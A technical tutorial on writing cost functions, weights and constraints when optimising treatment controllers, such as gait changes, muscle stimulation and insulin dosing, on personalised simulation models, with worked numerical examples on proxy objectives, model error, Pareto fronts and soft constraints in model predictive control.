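# Specifying rewards and costs when a controller is optimised on an imperfect personalised model

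## Optimising a controller on a model of one person

Model-based treatment design fits a computer simulation to one person's measurements, then searches within the simulation for the treatment or device settings that score best. Researchers have used it to plan new ways of walking for people with arthritis or stroke, and to adjust the insulin pumps of people with type 1 diabetes. Whoever runs the search supplies a formula that scores each candidate, and the search returns the one that scores highest in the simulation. If the formula or the simulation is wrong, that candidate can be a poor choice for the patient. Much of the skill is therefore in writing the formula and judging how far to trust a good score.

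Salati, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Research*, work through a typical task for a 47-year-old man with osteoarthritis on the inner side of both knees. At each step, the ground pushes up along a line that passes to the inner side of the knee, which tends to bend the leg into a bow. Engineers call this turning effect the knee adduction moment and measure it in newton metres (Nm). In a simulation that closely reproduced the man's walking, it peaked at about 44 Nm in the right knee and 43 Nm in the left. Clinical studies have associated the best long-term outcomes with peaks below 2.5% of body weight times height, or 30.3 Nm for him. He might get below that by walking with his knees pushed inwards, called medial thrust gait, or through high tibial osteotomy, an operation in which a surgeon cuts the shin bone and resets its angle. The task is to find the right gait or bone angle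 for him.

In principle, the patient could find the gait by trial and error on his own legs. A therapist would suggest a change, a laboratory would measure the moment, and they would repeat the process. This is impossible with surgery, because the surgeon cuts the bone only once, and with other treatments the repetition itself is a problem. Warner, Audu and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental feasibility of personalized functional neuromuscular stimulation stepping patterns developed in silico*, worked with a person with a spinal cord injury who steps with the help of electrical pulses to the leg muscles. Clinicians usually tune such pulses by hand for each person, which is slow and tiring. Because it is hard to coordinate many muscles, typical patterns use maximal stimulation, which brings on fatigue sooner.

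Testing insulin dosing algorithms on people is dangerous because too large a dose can lower blood glucose enough to cause a collapse. According to *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems*, simulated patients let engineers test these algorithms quickly and cheaply without endangering anyone. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted one simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padova, as a substitute for animal trials. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* reports that the simulator's makers created 300 virtual people by sampling from the range of values found in the diabetic population.

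Researchers can test an algorithm meant for everybody on a virtual population, but to tune a controller for one patient they need a personalised model, a simulation with parameters fitted to that patient's measurements. Such a model is often called a digital twin. Kovatchev, Colmegna and colleagues (2025), in *Human-machine co-adaptation to automated insulin delivery*, built one for each of 72 people with type 1 diabetes. Every two weeks their software re-optimised the settings of each person's insulin system, and users could replay their own data under other settings. Time in the target glucose range rose from 72% to 77%. Because the routine combined automatic optimisation with the users' own experiments, the trial does not show that optimisation alone produced the gain. In UVA School of Medicine's *CDT Researchers Find the Future of Diabetes Management Isn't Automation* (2026), Kovatchev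 said the twin lets a person "ask, 'What if?', without consequences", though this is true only until the person applies the answer outside the simulation.

### The problem in words and in symbols

The *state* of a system is the set of quantities that describe it at one moment in enough detail to predict what it will do next under a given input. In a walking model, these are mainly the positions and velocities of the joints. In an insulin model, they include the glucose in the blood and the insulin that has not yet reached the blood. The *controls* are the quantities the designer may set from moment to moment, such as the torque at a joint, the signal to a muscle or the rate of an insulin pump.

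A controller is a *policy*, a rule that chooses an action in each state. For example, an automated insulin system reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and doses accordingly. A muscle stimulator that plays back a stored pattern is a limiting case, because its actions depend only on time.

A *cost* is a number to be minimised. A *reward* is a cost with its sign reversed, so it is maximised. Most costs add several terms together. Warner and colleagues penalised their simulated walker for muscle effort, and more heavily for forces that represented leaning on a walking frame, because they wanted the legs to do the work. A *constraint* is a condition that the solution must meet, specified separately from the cost. In the same study, one constraint required the knees to be straight when both feet were coming to the ground, and another prevented the legs from passing through each other, which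 is physically impossible for real legs.

*Optimal control* means computing the control signals over time that minimise a stated cost while obeying stated constraints. Denayer, Alfio and colleagues (2025), in *A PRISMA systematic review through time on predictive musculoskeletal simulations*, give the general problem for a muscle-driven body. With slightly different letters it reads:

    minimise     J(x, u)    over x(t) and u(t)
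    subject to   dx/dt = f(x, u)
                 0 ≤ u(t) ≤ 1
                 cᵢ(x, u) = 0

Here x(t) is the state over time and u(t) the controls, which are muscle excitations from 0 (silent) to 1 (full). The function f is the model, which gives the rate at which the state changes under a given control. The conditions cᵢ describe the task, such as keeping a certain speed or ending a stride in the posture in which it began. J is the cost. The measurements of the person enter mainly through f, and the designer's intentions through J and the cᵢ.

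When no existing model of the nervous system supplies the controls, researchers mostly use two families of methods to find them, direct collocation and reinforcement learning. Direct collocation divides the movement into short intervals and solves for the states and controls at all of them together, requiring the final solution to satisfy the equations of motion. Reinforcement learning runs a policy in the simulator over many trials and adjusts it after each batch to increase the reward in later trials.

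Of the 114 studies that Denayer and colleagues reviewed, 42% used optimal control and 29% used reinforcement learning with neural networks. A walking simulation with 54 muscles took 10,000 hours of processor time in 2001, but a more recent one with 92 muscles took 36 minutes. At that speed, a designer can look at an odd result, rewrite the cost and run the problem again the same afternoon. Faster computing doesn't improve J or f, though, and these are the only information either family of methods has about what the patient needs.

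### From measurements to a trial

The work has four steps: fit the model, state the problem, solve it, and try the answer on the person.

In *The Neuromusculoskeletal Modeling Pipeline*, Hammond, Williams and colleagues (2025) divide the fitting of a walking model into four parts. They start with a generic skeleton scaled to the person's size and move the knee and ankle axes until markers on the simulated body lie close to those that cameras tracked on the real one. They then adjust muscle properties such as fibre and tendon length until the muscles' recorded electrical activity produces the joint moments seen in the laboratory. They represent neural control by a few shared signals, called muscle synergies, each of which drives many muscles in fixed proportions. They model foot contact as a grid of springs under the sole, with stiffnesses chosen to reproduce the forces that the treadmill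 recorded.

A given task may not need all four. Salati and colleagues fitted only the joints and the foot contact for the man with bad knees, because the adduction moment depends on the skeleton's motion and external forces. Fitting the joints reduced the average distance between simulated and measured markers from 0.89 to 0.57 cm.

The designer states the problem by choosing J and the constraints. For the new gait, Salati and colleagues used a cost term that penalises adduction moments above a set level, along with terms and constraints that limit how far the feet and trunk may depart from the man's normal walking. Their software scales each term by the deviation the designer will tolerate, so the chosen tolerances also set the priorities among the terms.

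They then solved it in stages. The first run required only that the walk obey the laws of motion and stay near the data, and it matched every joint angle to within 1.8 degrees on average. A second run checked the set-up. The last run introduced the treatment. Both the new gait and the operation reduced the peak moments to the target, and the operation needed a correction of about 6 degrees. The final run for the operation took about seven minutes on a desktop processor.

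The fourth step is the easiest for published designs to leave out. Salati and colleagues state that nobody has validated their surgical solution, although 6 degrees is within the usual range for the operation. Hammond and colleagues predicted that a man who had had a stroke could walk 60% faster using the same metabolic energy per unit of time if he recruited his muscle synergies differently, but they call the treatment hypothetical. The 2012 review *Diabetes Technology* notes that an insulin controller's good performance in simulation does not guarantee good performance in the body, though simulation can expose instability and rule out poor candidates.

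Warner and colleagues did take the fourth step. Their participant walked with both a hand-tuned stimulation pattern and the optimised one, which delivered 58% less electrical charge on average and reduced arm effort by 10.5% during the swing of the left leg. The model was rough. They had scaled its skeleton to a 76 kg able-bodied volunteer, although the participant weighed 53 kg. They had also taken muscle strengths from the literature, and adjusted for the participant's real strength only in the test sessions. One person is weak evidence, but the case suggests that a crude model can produce a useful solution if someone then tests and corrects that solution on the patient.

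### Two gaps

A driver who wants a restful journey asks a route planner for the shortest route. The map is accurate, but the planner sends her through a city centre at rush hour because she asked for the wrong thing. Another driver does want the shortest route, but his map still shows a bridge that closed last winter. The planner sends him over the bridge because it would make the route shorter.

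The first driver suffered from *objective error*, a gap between the written objective and the true one, and the second from *model error*, a gap between the model and the real system. A little algebra keeps them apart. Write J for the written cost and J* for the true cost, in the same units, and let π be some policy. The difference between the score on the computer and what the person actually experiences is then:

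    J(π, model) − J*(π, person)
        =  [ J(π, model) − J(π, person) ]       model error
        +  [ J(π, person) − J*(π, person) ]     objective error

Better measurements can shrink the first bracket but do not change the second. Errors do harm when they differ between policies, because a search for the lowest score favours policies whose scores the errors make too low. An error of the same size for every policy would not change their ranking. A small average error is therefore weak reassurance. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a model can predict accurately and still rank policies in the wrong order.

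A *proxy* is a written objective that stands in for the true one. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimising the proxy raises the proxy score and lowers the true objective, which is essentially the informal definition in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026). Some definitions measure the loss against a reference policy, a known and acceptable way of acting. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts one of these from earlier work. *Model exploitation* is the counterpart for the second gap, and occurs when errors in the model make the optimiser prefer a policy that is worse in the real system. *RENEW* (2026) explains that the policy finds places where the model misjudges what happens next, and collects high returns there that do not carry over to reality. Neither term implies an intention to cheat, and in the closed-bridge example, which is a case of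 model exploitation, the planner only added up distances.

Either gap alone can spoil a treatment. Suppose the knee model is exact, so the man learns the new gait and his peak moments fall to 30.3 Nm as predicted. The adduction moment is still only a surrogate for the force on the inner side of the joint, and it can fall without that force falling. *Altered gait strategies show inconsistent medial compartment unloading* reports that patients awaiting osteotomy had a higher estimated force there early in the step when they adopted medial thrust gait.

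Even if the moment is the right thing to reduce, the solver can choose a movement that a particular patient cannot coordinate, because the knee model has no muscles or nervous system. Medial thrust gait had worked for one earlier subject, but Salati and colleagues report that others in a small pilot study could not achieve it, and suggest that the missing neural control may be why.

Fitting the model more closely will not always help, because fitting optimises predictive accuracy, while the controller needs a model that responds correctly to its actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists this mismatch among the basic limitations of reinforcement learning with a fitted model. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* (Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues, 2026) compared neural networks trained on individual patients' glucose records with a forecast that simply repeats the last reading. The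 repeated reading beat every network at one and two hours ahead, although it cannot respond to insulin at all. One network was built around physiological knowledge and trained with a penalty that pushes insulin to lower glucose. Without that penalty, its response to extra insulin had the wrong sign, so an optimiser using such a network to bring down high glucose would withhold insulin.

The two failures look alike on the computer because the solver reports a low cost in both cases. An experimenter can tell them apart in a trial by measuring both the quantity in the cost function and the outcome the patient cares about. If the man's adduction moment does not fall as predicted, the model is at fault. If it falls but his knee does not improve, the designer should look first at the cost function.

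## Writing the cost terms and setting their weights

Most cost functions add quantities that have no unit in common. In a walking model, joint moments are in newton metres, joint angles are in degrees, and muscle activation has no unit. Suppose a simulated walk misses the measured knee moment by 4 Nm and the measured knee angle by 1.5 degrees. If an engineer squares both errors and adds them, the cost is 16 + 2.25. If she records angles in radians instead, the angle error becomes 0.026 and its square is 0.0007, so it contributes almost nothing to the cost. A solver would then accept a much larger error in the angle for a slight improvement in the moment, only because of the choice of unit.

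### Putting errors on one scale

Hammond and colleagues remove the units in their Neuromusculoskeletal Modeling (NMSM) Pipeline by dividing every error by a deviation that the designer would accept. Each cost term has the form

    cost = ( (value − error centre) / maximum allowable error )²

The *error centre* is the value at which the term is zero. A *tracking term* penalises departure from measured or previously computed data, so its error centre is that data and can change over time. The *maximum allowable error* is the deviation from the centre at which the term equals one.

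With an allowance of 2 Nm, the 4 Nm error adds (4/2)² = 4 to the cost. With an allowance of 3 degrees, the 1.5-degree error adds (1.5/3)² = 0.25. The total is 4.25, and it would be the same in radians because the allowance is converted along with the error. Halving the moment error would lower the total by 3, while removing the angle error would lower it by only 0.25, so the solver will mainly reduce the moment error.

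Setting an allowance is equivalent to weighting the squared error by one over the allowance squared. An allowance of 2 Nm gives a weight of 1/4, and an allowance of 3 degrees gives 1/9. Doubling an allowance therefore quarters the cost, so a 4 Nm error adds 4 to the total when the allowance is 2 Nm but only 1 when it is 4 Nm. Halving a term's weight takes only a 41% increase in its allowance. Allowances are easier to choose than weights because a physiotherapist can judge whether a 3-degree error at the knee would matter, whereas hardly anyone can judge whether a weight should be 0.11.

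The word "maximum" is misleading, because the solver can exceed the allowance. An error 10% above it adds 1.21 to the cost and an error 10% below it adds 0.81, with no jump in between. The solver will exceed an allowance whenever doing so reduces the other cost terms by more than it adds. An intolerable deviation needs a constraint instead of a cost term.

Hammond and colleagues advise setting the allowance of each tracking term by how important the measurement is and how much confidence there is in it. These can conflict. For example, the activity of a deep hip muscle may matter a great deal to a treatment, but if the laboratory had to estimate it from neighbouring muscles, a tight allowance makes the solver reproduce the estimation errors, while a loose one lets it ignore the muscle. A single allowance cannot account for both the importance of a measurement and the uncertainty in it, which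 may partly explain why Hammond and colleagues call a good tracking solution the hardest thing to obtain with their software.

Time needs similar treatment. Some terms concern a single number, such as the energy used over a whole stride. Others concern a curve, such as the knee angle throughout the stride, and the software integrates their cost over time. It then divides by the final time T:

    cost = (1/T) ∫ ( (value(t) − error centre(t)) / maximum allowable error )² dt,   from 0 to T

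If a stride lasts 1.5 seconds and the error equals its allowance throughout, the term without the division by duration would equal 1.5, or 1,500 if the engineer measured time in milliseconds. With the division, it equals 1, the same as an energy term whose error equals its own allowance. The division matters even more when the solver can choose the duration of the movement, as the design tool in the NMSM Pipeline permits. Without it, the solver could reduce the tracking term by shortening the stride, because the integral would cover less time.

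Averaging over the stride gives brief errors little weight. If the allowed error is 2 Nm, a 6 Nm error lasting a tenth of the stride adds (6/2)² × 0.1 = 0.9 to the cost. A steady 2 Nm error adds 1, although the short peak might be worse for the knee. A designer who cares about peak error has to add a separate term for it.

### Choices inside equal weights

The NMSM Pipeline gives all its cost terms equal weight. This sounds neutral, but the designer still decides how many terms there are.

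If the designer enters the same quantity in the cost three times, its weight triples, as though she had divided its allowance by 1.7. Including several related quantities has nearly the same effect and is easier to do unknowingly. Williams, Li and Fregly (2026), in *Synergy-based feedforward with minimal feedback control predicts walking over multiple cycles*, penalised errors in joint angles, velocities and accelerations, ground forces, joint loads and heel motion. A knee that bends differently from the recording changes all of these, so the cost penalises the same departure several times. This does no obvious harm when the purpose is to reproduce a recording, as it was in that study, but it can matter a good deal when the designer wants the patient to move differently.

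A *design term* is a cost term that asks for the change the treatment should produce. Suppose that without treatment the design term misses its target by three allowances, so it costs 9. Suppose also that the full treatment would move each of 20 tracked quantities by one allowance. If everything changes in proportion and the solver carries out a fraction x of the treatment, the cost is

    9(1 − x)² + 20x²

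This is lowest at x = 9/(9 + 20), or 0.31, so the solver stops at less than a third of the intended change. With one tracking term instead of 20, it would have reached 0.9. To get back to 0.9 with all 20, the designer can either multiply the design term's weight by 20, which means dividing its allowance by about 4.5, or average the tracking terms instead of summing them. At x = 0.31 the solver has converged and the patient has improved a little, so the designer may wrongly conclude that the patient's body permits no more.

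Researchers often set weights by looking at the results. In *Computational Design of FastFES Treatment to Improve Propulsive Force Symmetry*, Sauder, Meyer and colleagues (2019) planned electrical stimulation for a man who had had a stroke about eight years earlier and had not responded to the standard pattern. When fitting his muscle model, they weighted errors in hip moment twice as heavily as errors at the knee and ankle, because this made the remaining errors similar in size at all three joints. Their cost for designing the treatment had only two terms, one penalising jerky movement and the other penalising the difference between the legs in forward and backward push against the ground. They made the weight on the second term as large as they could without visibly affecting the predicted motion.

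Setting the weight by eye is a reasonable way to keep a prediction believable, but it means that how hard the solver pursues the treatment goal depends on someone's visual judgement. The model predicted a 41% reduction in the asymmetry of push with the standard muscles and timing, and 64% when the solver chose both. The movements of the two legs did not become noticeably more alike. The cost had no term for symmetry of movement, which is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero, and Sauder and colleagues conclude that improving it would take explicit requirements on the motion.

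### A target value, or as little as possible

A designer can use the same formula to minimise a quantity, by setting the error centre to zero, or to keep it close to a target, by setting the centre to that target. In the second case, the term penalises a result below the target as heavily as one equally far above it.

The choice of where to centre the term matters a great deal for the man with osteoarthritis, whose target for the peak knee moment was 30.3 Nm. With an allowance of 2 Nm and the term centred on 30.3, the cost is zero when the peak reaches the target and 4 when the peak is 26.3 Nm, which is 4 Nm below the target. If the designer centres the term on zero instead, a peak of 30.3 Nm still has a cost of about 230, and lowering it by one more newton metre reduces the cost by about 15. The solver could then lower the total cost by letting a joint with an allowance of 3 degrees depart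 by 11 degrees, which adds only 13. The patient would walk much more strangely, and the knee moment would fall further than the clinical studies had recommended.

Salati and colleagues penalised only moments above a set level, which avoids both problems. At or below that level the penalty is zero, so it neither rewards further reduction nor penalises a lower moment caused by another term.

Several of the built-in design terms in the NMSM Pipeline use target values, including those for the push and braking of the feet and for the energy used in walking. In the stroke design, Hammond and colleagues set a target 10% below the original energy use, and the solution was 9.9% below. A target therefore gives the designer good control, provided she knows the right value. If she sets the energy target too high, the cost term will penalise a walk that uses less energy and push the solution towards using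 more.

Minimisation suits quantities such as muscle effort, where less is better and no particular value is right. The allowance in such a term acts as an ordinary weight rather than a tolerance, because nobody expects a person to walk with no effort. The designer therefore has to find it by experiment. For one such term, used to estimate muscle activity without recordings, Hammond and colleagues suggest adjusting the allowance until the activations are the expected size.

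### Compromises that no weights will select

Designers usually combine objectives in a *weighted sum*. They multiply each score by a weight, add the results and minimise the total. This method can miss good solutions however carefully they choose the weights.

Imagine three designs, each with two scores, where lower is better on both. Design A scores (0, 10), design B scores (6, 6) and design C scores (10, 0). Give the first score a weight w between 0 and 1, and the second the rest, 1 − w. The totals are

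    A:  10(1 − w)        B:  6        C:  10w

The totals of A and C always add up to 10, so one of them is always 5 or less, and the optimiser never chooses B, whose total is 6. As the designer raises w from 0 to 1, the optimiser chooses C until w reaches one half and then switches to A. She may never learn that B was available as a compromise.

B is still a respectable choice, because neither of the others improves on one of its scores without doing worse on the other. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026), in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, call such a design *efficient*. The scores of all the efficient designs make up the *Pareto front*, which for two objectives is often a curve. Optimising a weighted sum with positive weights always returns an efficient design, but it cannot return all of them. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls the points it misses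 *unsupported*.

Das and Dennis (1997) explained this geometrically in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*. On a graph with one score along each axis, all points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line. Minimising the total means sliding that line towards lower scores as long as it touches a design. The straight line from A to C passes through (5, 5), and B lies on the worse side of it, so any equal-total line through B has A or C on its better side. Had B scored (4, 4), it would have won for every w between 0.4 and 0.6. Weighted sums can reach every part of the front only if the front is convex, which here means it bulges towards low scores.

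The argument applies to the numbers the designer adds. If the scores are errors measured in allowances, and the NMSM formula squares them before adding, the three designs become (0, 100), (36, 36) and (100, 0). B now has the lowest weighted sum for w between 0.36 and 0.64. Squaring favours compromises because it penalises one large error more than two moderate ones. It doesn't remove the limitation, since a compromise at (8, 8) becomes (64, 64) and has a weighted sum of 64 at every w, while at least one of the extremes always has a sum of 50 or less.

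A convex front causes a milder difficulty. Das and Dennis note that evenly spaced weights usually give unevenly spaced designs. Suppose the second score equals (10 − first score)²/10. Raising w from 0 to 0.5 lowers the first score from 10 to 5. Raising it to 0.67 lowers that score to 0, and every higher weight gives the same design. Ten evenly spaced weights would therefore give several identical designs and very few from the range where a small change in weight changes the design most. Marler and Arora (2010), in *The weighted sum method for multi-objective optimization*, found fundamental deficiencies in weights as a way of stating preferences in advance. The example suggests one reason, that a designer can't tell what a weight of 0.6 means without knowing the shape of the front.

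It is less clear how often the fronts in real problems are non-convex. *An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control* (2009) states that fronts in optimal control are frequently discontinuous. It also reports that Mitchell and Sastry, who used weighted sums to plan paths, had no trouble with non-convexity in their experiments. De Weer and colleagues computed fronts for load-bearing structures, which consisted of pieces from different families of designs, with gaps and inward bends where one family took over from another. Walking may well be similar, because a person can unload a knee by pushing it inwards or by leaning the trunk, and a partial mixture of the two may not work well. This is a guess by analogy, as none of these studies examined gait.

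### Bounds, rankings and the worst miss

One alternative is to minimise a single objective and put a bound on each of the others. If the designer requires the second score to be at most 7, A is excluded, and B beats C on the first score. De Weer and colleagues explain that every efficient design is a solution for some set of bounds. But the bounds can be awkward to choose. If one is tighter than any design can achieve, the problem has no solution, and if it is too loose, it has no effect. The answer can also be sensitive to the exact bound. With a bound of 5.9 instead of 7, B misses the bound by 0.1 and the solver returns C, which has a first score of 10.

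The designer can also rank the objectives by priority. The solver first finds the best achievable value of the most important objective, then uses the next objective to choose among the designs that achieve it. This suits cases where no gain in comfort justifies any loss of safety. Applied strictly, it selects A in the example, because A alone has the best first score, and the second objective has no influence. To make ranking useful, the designer usually has to allow some slack. If she accepts any design within 6 points of the best first score, both A and B qualify, and the solver chooses B for its better second score. The slack acts as a bound on the first objective, but because she measures it from the best achievable value, it can never make the problem impossible to solve.

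De Weer and colleagues favour a method from Pascoletti and Serafini. The designer names a desired value aᵢ for each objective fᵢ and a rate rᵢ at which she would let it slip. The solver then finds the smallest common slip t:

    minimise t    subject to    fᵢ ≤ aᵢ + t·rᵢ    for every objective i

With desired values of zero and equal rates, A and C need t = 10 and B needs 6, so B is the best of the three. If the rates are maximum allowable errors, t is the worst objective's miss divided by its allowable error. The designer can therefore keep the allowable errors she has already chosen and minimise the largest scaled miss instead of the sum of squares. Unlike fixed bounds, desired values give a solution even when they are poorly chosen. However, t depends only on the worst objective, so the solver may stop without improving the others once it has minimised that one.

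### Inferring the weights from behaviour

All these methods leave the designer to decide what matters. *Inverse optimal control* instead tries to infer this from a person's recorded behaviour, by looking for the weights under which that behaviour, or something close to it, would have been optimal.

In *Inverse Optimal Control of Muscle Force Sharing During Pathological Gait*, Bečanović, Bonnet and colleagues (2025) applied inverse optimal control to two men whose strokes had weakened their right sides. One was 79 and scored 32 out of 34 on a clinical test of leg function. The other was 62, scored 25 and had marked spasticity, which is muscle overactivity that increases with the speed of stretching. Both walked on a treadmill at about half a metre per second.

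The behaviour in question was how each leg divides its work among its muscles. A leg has far more muscles than joints, so many combinations of muscle force produce the same joint moments. Modellers usually pick one combination by assuming that the nervous system minimises something, but they disagree about what. Bečanović and colleagues collected 15 candidates from the literature, including average muscle force, peak activation, metabolic energy and muscle power, which is force times the speed at which the muscle shortens or lengthens. They then solved one optimisation inside another:

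    outer:   choose weights wᵢ ≥ 0 that sum to 1
             to minimise the squared difference between F(w) and the reference forces

    inner:   F(w) = the muscle forces that minimise  Σ wᵢ φᵢ
             while producing the measured joint moments
             and staying between each muscle's minimum and maximum force

Here φᵢ is the i-th candidate. Each candidate was divided by its largest value in the data to make the weights comparable, which again removes the units. Each leg supplied ten strides of 101 samples, and each fit took five to ten hours.

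The table gives typical (root-mean-square) errors in muscle force, in newtons. For scale, 200 N is about the weight of a 20 kg load.

| Leg | Largest fitted weights | Error with fitted weights | Error with best single candidate | Error with the other man's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 79, stronger leg | peak activation 0.94 | 178 | 187 | 184 |
| Man of 79, weaker leg | power 0.56, root-mean-square activation 0.34 | 213 | 236 | 283 |
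| Man of 62, stronger leg | root-mean-square activation 0.47, power 0.27 | 205 | 208 | 216 |
| Man of 62, weaker leg | power 0.90 | 165 | 181 | 257 |

The weights carried over from one man to the other fairly well for the stronger legs but not for the weaker ones. When Bečanović and colleagues applied the younger man's weights to the older man's weaker leg, 13 of the 15 candidates used alone gave a smaller error than the weighted combination did. The correlation between predicted and reference forces fell from 0.61 to 0.31.

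The fitted weights gave the lowest error in every leg, but that is weak evidence for them. A weighted combination includes each single candidate as a special case, with one weight at 1 and the rest at 0, so a successful fit cannot do worse than any single candidate on the data used to fit it. Bečanović and colleagues fitted the weights to all ten strides of each leg, so the exchange between the two men is the only clearly independent test. The reference forces are also estimates, from a model driven by the muscles' electrical activity, because nobody can measure the forces of all these muscles in a living leg. The errors in the table are therefore differences between two models' estimates.

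A term's weight is also not a simple measure of its importance. In the older man's stronger leg, peak activation received 94% of the weight, yet used alone it gave an error of 214 N, compared with 187 N for root-mean-square activation alone. Adding the terms that shared the remaining 6% reduced the error to 178 N, probably because minimising the peak constrains only the most active muscles and the terms with small weights determine the rest.

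Such weights are personal and come from data, but they may not suit the cost function for a treatment, because the method returns weights for any behaviour, including behaviour that serves the person badly. Bečanović and colleagues suggest that control after a stroke may not be optimal, and they point out that the weights can reflect the build of the leg and the demands of the task as well as the person's control. The younger man's weaker leg moves as if it were avoiding muscle power. A treatment meant to help him walk faster would probably need more power from that leg at push-off, and a cost with 90% of its weight on low power would penalise the improvement. In general, a cost that fits the present gait perfectly has the present gait as its solution, so optimising it would produce no change.

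Inferred weights are better used inside the model, where they can help predict how a patient would divide force among his muscles if a brace or a new stimulation pattern changed his task. A separate design term then states the goal of the treatment. The prediction still depends on his control being the same after treatment as before, though months of training may be intended to change it. Hammond and colleagues say researchers must answer two questions before using the software to design treatments for actual patients, and one is how a patient's control should change in response to a simulated treatment.

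## Choosing constraints, penalties and safety margins

Some requirements should hold however the solver trades off the cost terms. A *hard constraint* is a condition that the solution must satisfy, even if violating it would lower the cost. A *soft constraint* permits violations, but the designer adds a penalty for them to the cost function.

### What belongs in a constraint

Hard constraints suit the requirements that define the problem, such as the laws of motion, the range of a pump and the task itself. A solution that breaks one of these is impossible or solves a different problem, so its cost is meaningless. Preferences, agreement with imperfect measurements and goals that the patient may only partly reach belong in the cost.

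Hammond and colleagues made this distinction in their simulation of the man who had had a stroke. Their solver treats the motion of the body and the muscle signals as separate unknowns, so only constraints connect them. At each controlled joint, the moment from the muscles or other controls must match the moment the motion requires, within 0.01 Nm. Any unexplained force on the pelvis, where the model attaches the body to the ground, must stay within 1 N, and any unexplained moment within 0.1 Nm. The stride must also nearly repeat, with joints below the pelvis finishing within 0.05 radians (2.9 degrees) of where they started and joints above it within 0.1 radians.

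The following examples of what a solver could do if one of these were missing come from reasoning, not experiment. Without the first, it could copy the recorded motion and set the muscle signals separately, so a term for low energy use would produce a brisk walk with almost silent muscles. Without the second, an invisible force at the pelvis could carry part of the man's weight of about 790 N, as a harness would. Without the third, the stride could be a fall, in which the body starts upright and ends pitched forward, with gravity doing the work. In all three cases, the solver would report an energy saving that the man could not obtain.

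The energy target and the match to the recorded walk were both cost terms. When the solver reproduced that walk, its joint moments differed from the measured ones by 5.1 Nm on average, about 500 times the tolerance on the match between controls and motion. A looser match to the recordings is reasonable because they contain errors and partly contradict each other, which makes a perfect match to all of them impossible. A mismatch between the controls and the motion can only be a mistake, since both belong to the same simulation.

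Unlike a maximum allowable error, a constraint's tolerance allows any discrepancy within it without penalty and rules out any solution that exceeds it. The tolerance should therefore be too small to matter, because the solver can use all of it. One newton is about 0.1% of the man's weight. The tolerance on repetition is looser. A knee that ended every stride 2.9 degrees more bent than it began would be 29 degrees more bent after ten strides. This tolerance may be acceptable for studying one stride but not for predicting a long walk.

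### Hard limits, soft limits and the shape of the penalty

A hard constraint can leave the solver without a solution. This is useful to know when planning a gait in advance, because if no gait reaches the knee target while keeping the feet within their limits, the designer can decide which requirement to relax.

An optimisation problem with no solution is dangerous when the controller is already running. *Model predictive control* solves a short optimal control problem from the latest measurement, applies the first control, then measures and solves again. Suppose such a controller doses insulin under a hard rule that glucose must never be below 70 mg/dL, and the sensor reads 65. No dose can change the present reading, so no plan satisfies the rule and the solver returns no dose. *Embedded nonlinear model predictive control for obstacle avoidance using PANOC* (2019) explains that modelling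 errors and disturbances can leave the problem without a solution, which is why engineers commonly replace limits on the state with penalties.

Zeilinger, Morari and Jones (2014), in *Soft Constrained Model Predictive Control with Robust Stability Guarantees*, keep limits on the controls hard, because equipment cannot exceed its range, and soften limits on the state. A lower limit on glucose may therefore have to be soft even though it is the most important requirement in the problem. They also mention the cruder remedy of dropping the state limits over part of the prediction until a solution exists. This can allow large violations, and the designer cannot tune their size.

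How well a soft limit holds depends on the shape of the penalty. Suppose the cost is (u − 10)² and u should be at most 6. A hard limit gives u = 6. With penalties that apply only above 6, the solutions are

    quadratic:   minimise (u − 10)² + w(u − 6)²     gives   u = (10 + 6w)/(1 + w)
    linear:      minimise (u − 10)² + w(u − 6)      gives   u = 10 − w/2, until u reaches 6

| Penalty | Weight w | Solution u | Violation |
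|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Quadratic | 9 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| Quadratic | 99 | 6.04 | 0.04 |
| Linear | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Linear | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Linear | 8 or more | 6 | 0 |

At the limit, raising u lowers the original cost at a rate of 8 per unit. A quadratic penalty has zero slope there, so a small enough violation always lowers the original cost by more than the penalty it adds, whatever the weight. A linear penalty has its full slope as soon as u passes the limit, and once that slope reaches 8, no violation lowers the total cost.

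A penalty that reproduces the hard limit in this way is called *exact*. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000) discuss such penalties in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*. The threshold of 8 is the constraint's *Lagrange multiplier*, the rate at which the best achievable cost would fall if the designer relaxed the limit slightly. For convex problems, *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) gives the conditions under which a large enough linear weight produces the same solution as the hard limit. If no plan can satisfy the hard limit, the controller still gets a plan that violates it to some degree.

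It is hard to know how large the weight must be, because the multiplier changes with the situation. If the preferred value of u in the example moves from 10 to 20, the multiplier rises from 8 to 28, and a linear weight of 8 now gives u = 16. A fixed weight has to exceed the largest multiplier in any state the controller may meet. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) gives this bound but notes that it is hard to compute, partly because engineers often have no explicit description of the set of possible states.

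An enormous penalty weight is unsafe because, as the same paper notes, beyond some size the solver can no longer numerically detect changes in the original cost. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* also gives an example in which a large linear term may do harm. Zeilinger and colleagues combine a linear penalty, for exactness, with a quadratic penalty that helps tune the response to violations.

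Softening constraints can also remove the guarantee that the controller is stable, i.e. that it will bring the system back to its target. The usual proof requires a condition on where each prediction ends, and the proof fails if the designer softens that condition completely. Zeilinger and colleagues recovered the guarantee by relaxing the condition only as far as the limits on the controls allow.

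### Planning to stay short of the limit

Even a hard constraint or an exact penalty enforces the limit only in the model. This matters because optimal solutions tend to lie on a limit. In the example, the limit keeps u at 6, and without it u would be 10. In a convex problem, removing a limit changes nothing if the best solution lies strictly inside it, so the solution must touch any limit that affects the answer.

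An insulin controller penalised for high glucose will add insulin until the lowest predicted glucose reaches the allowed minimum. If the model is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate glucose, the patient's real glucose at that moment will be below the minimum about half the time.

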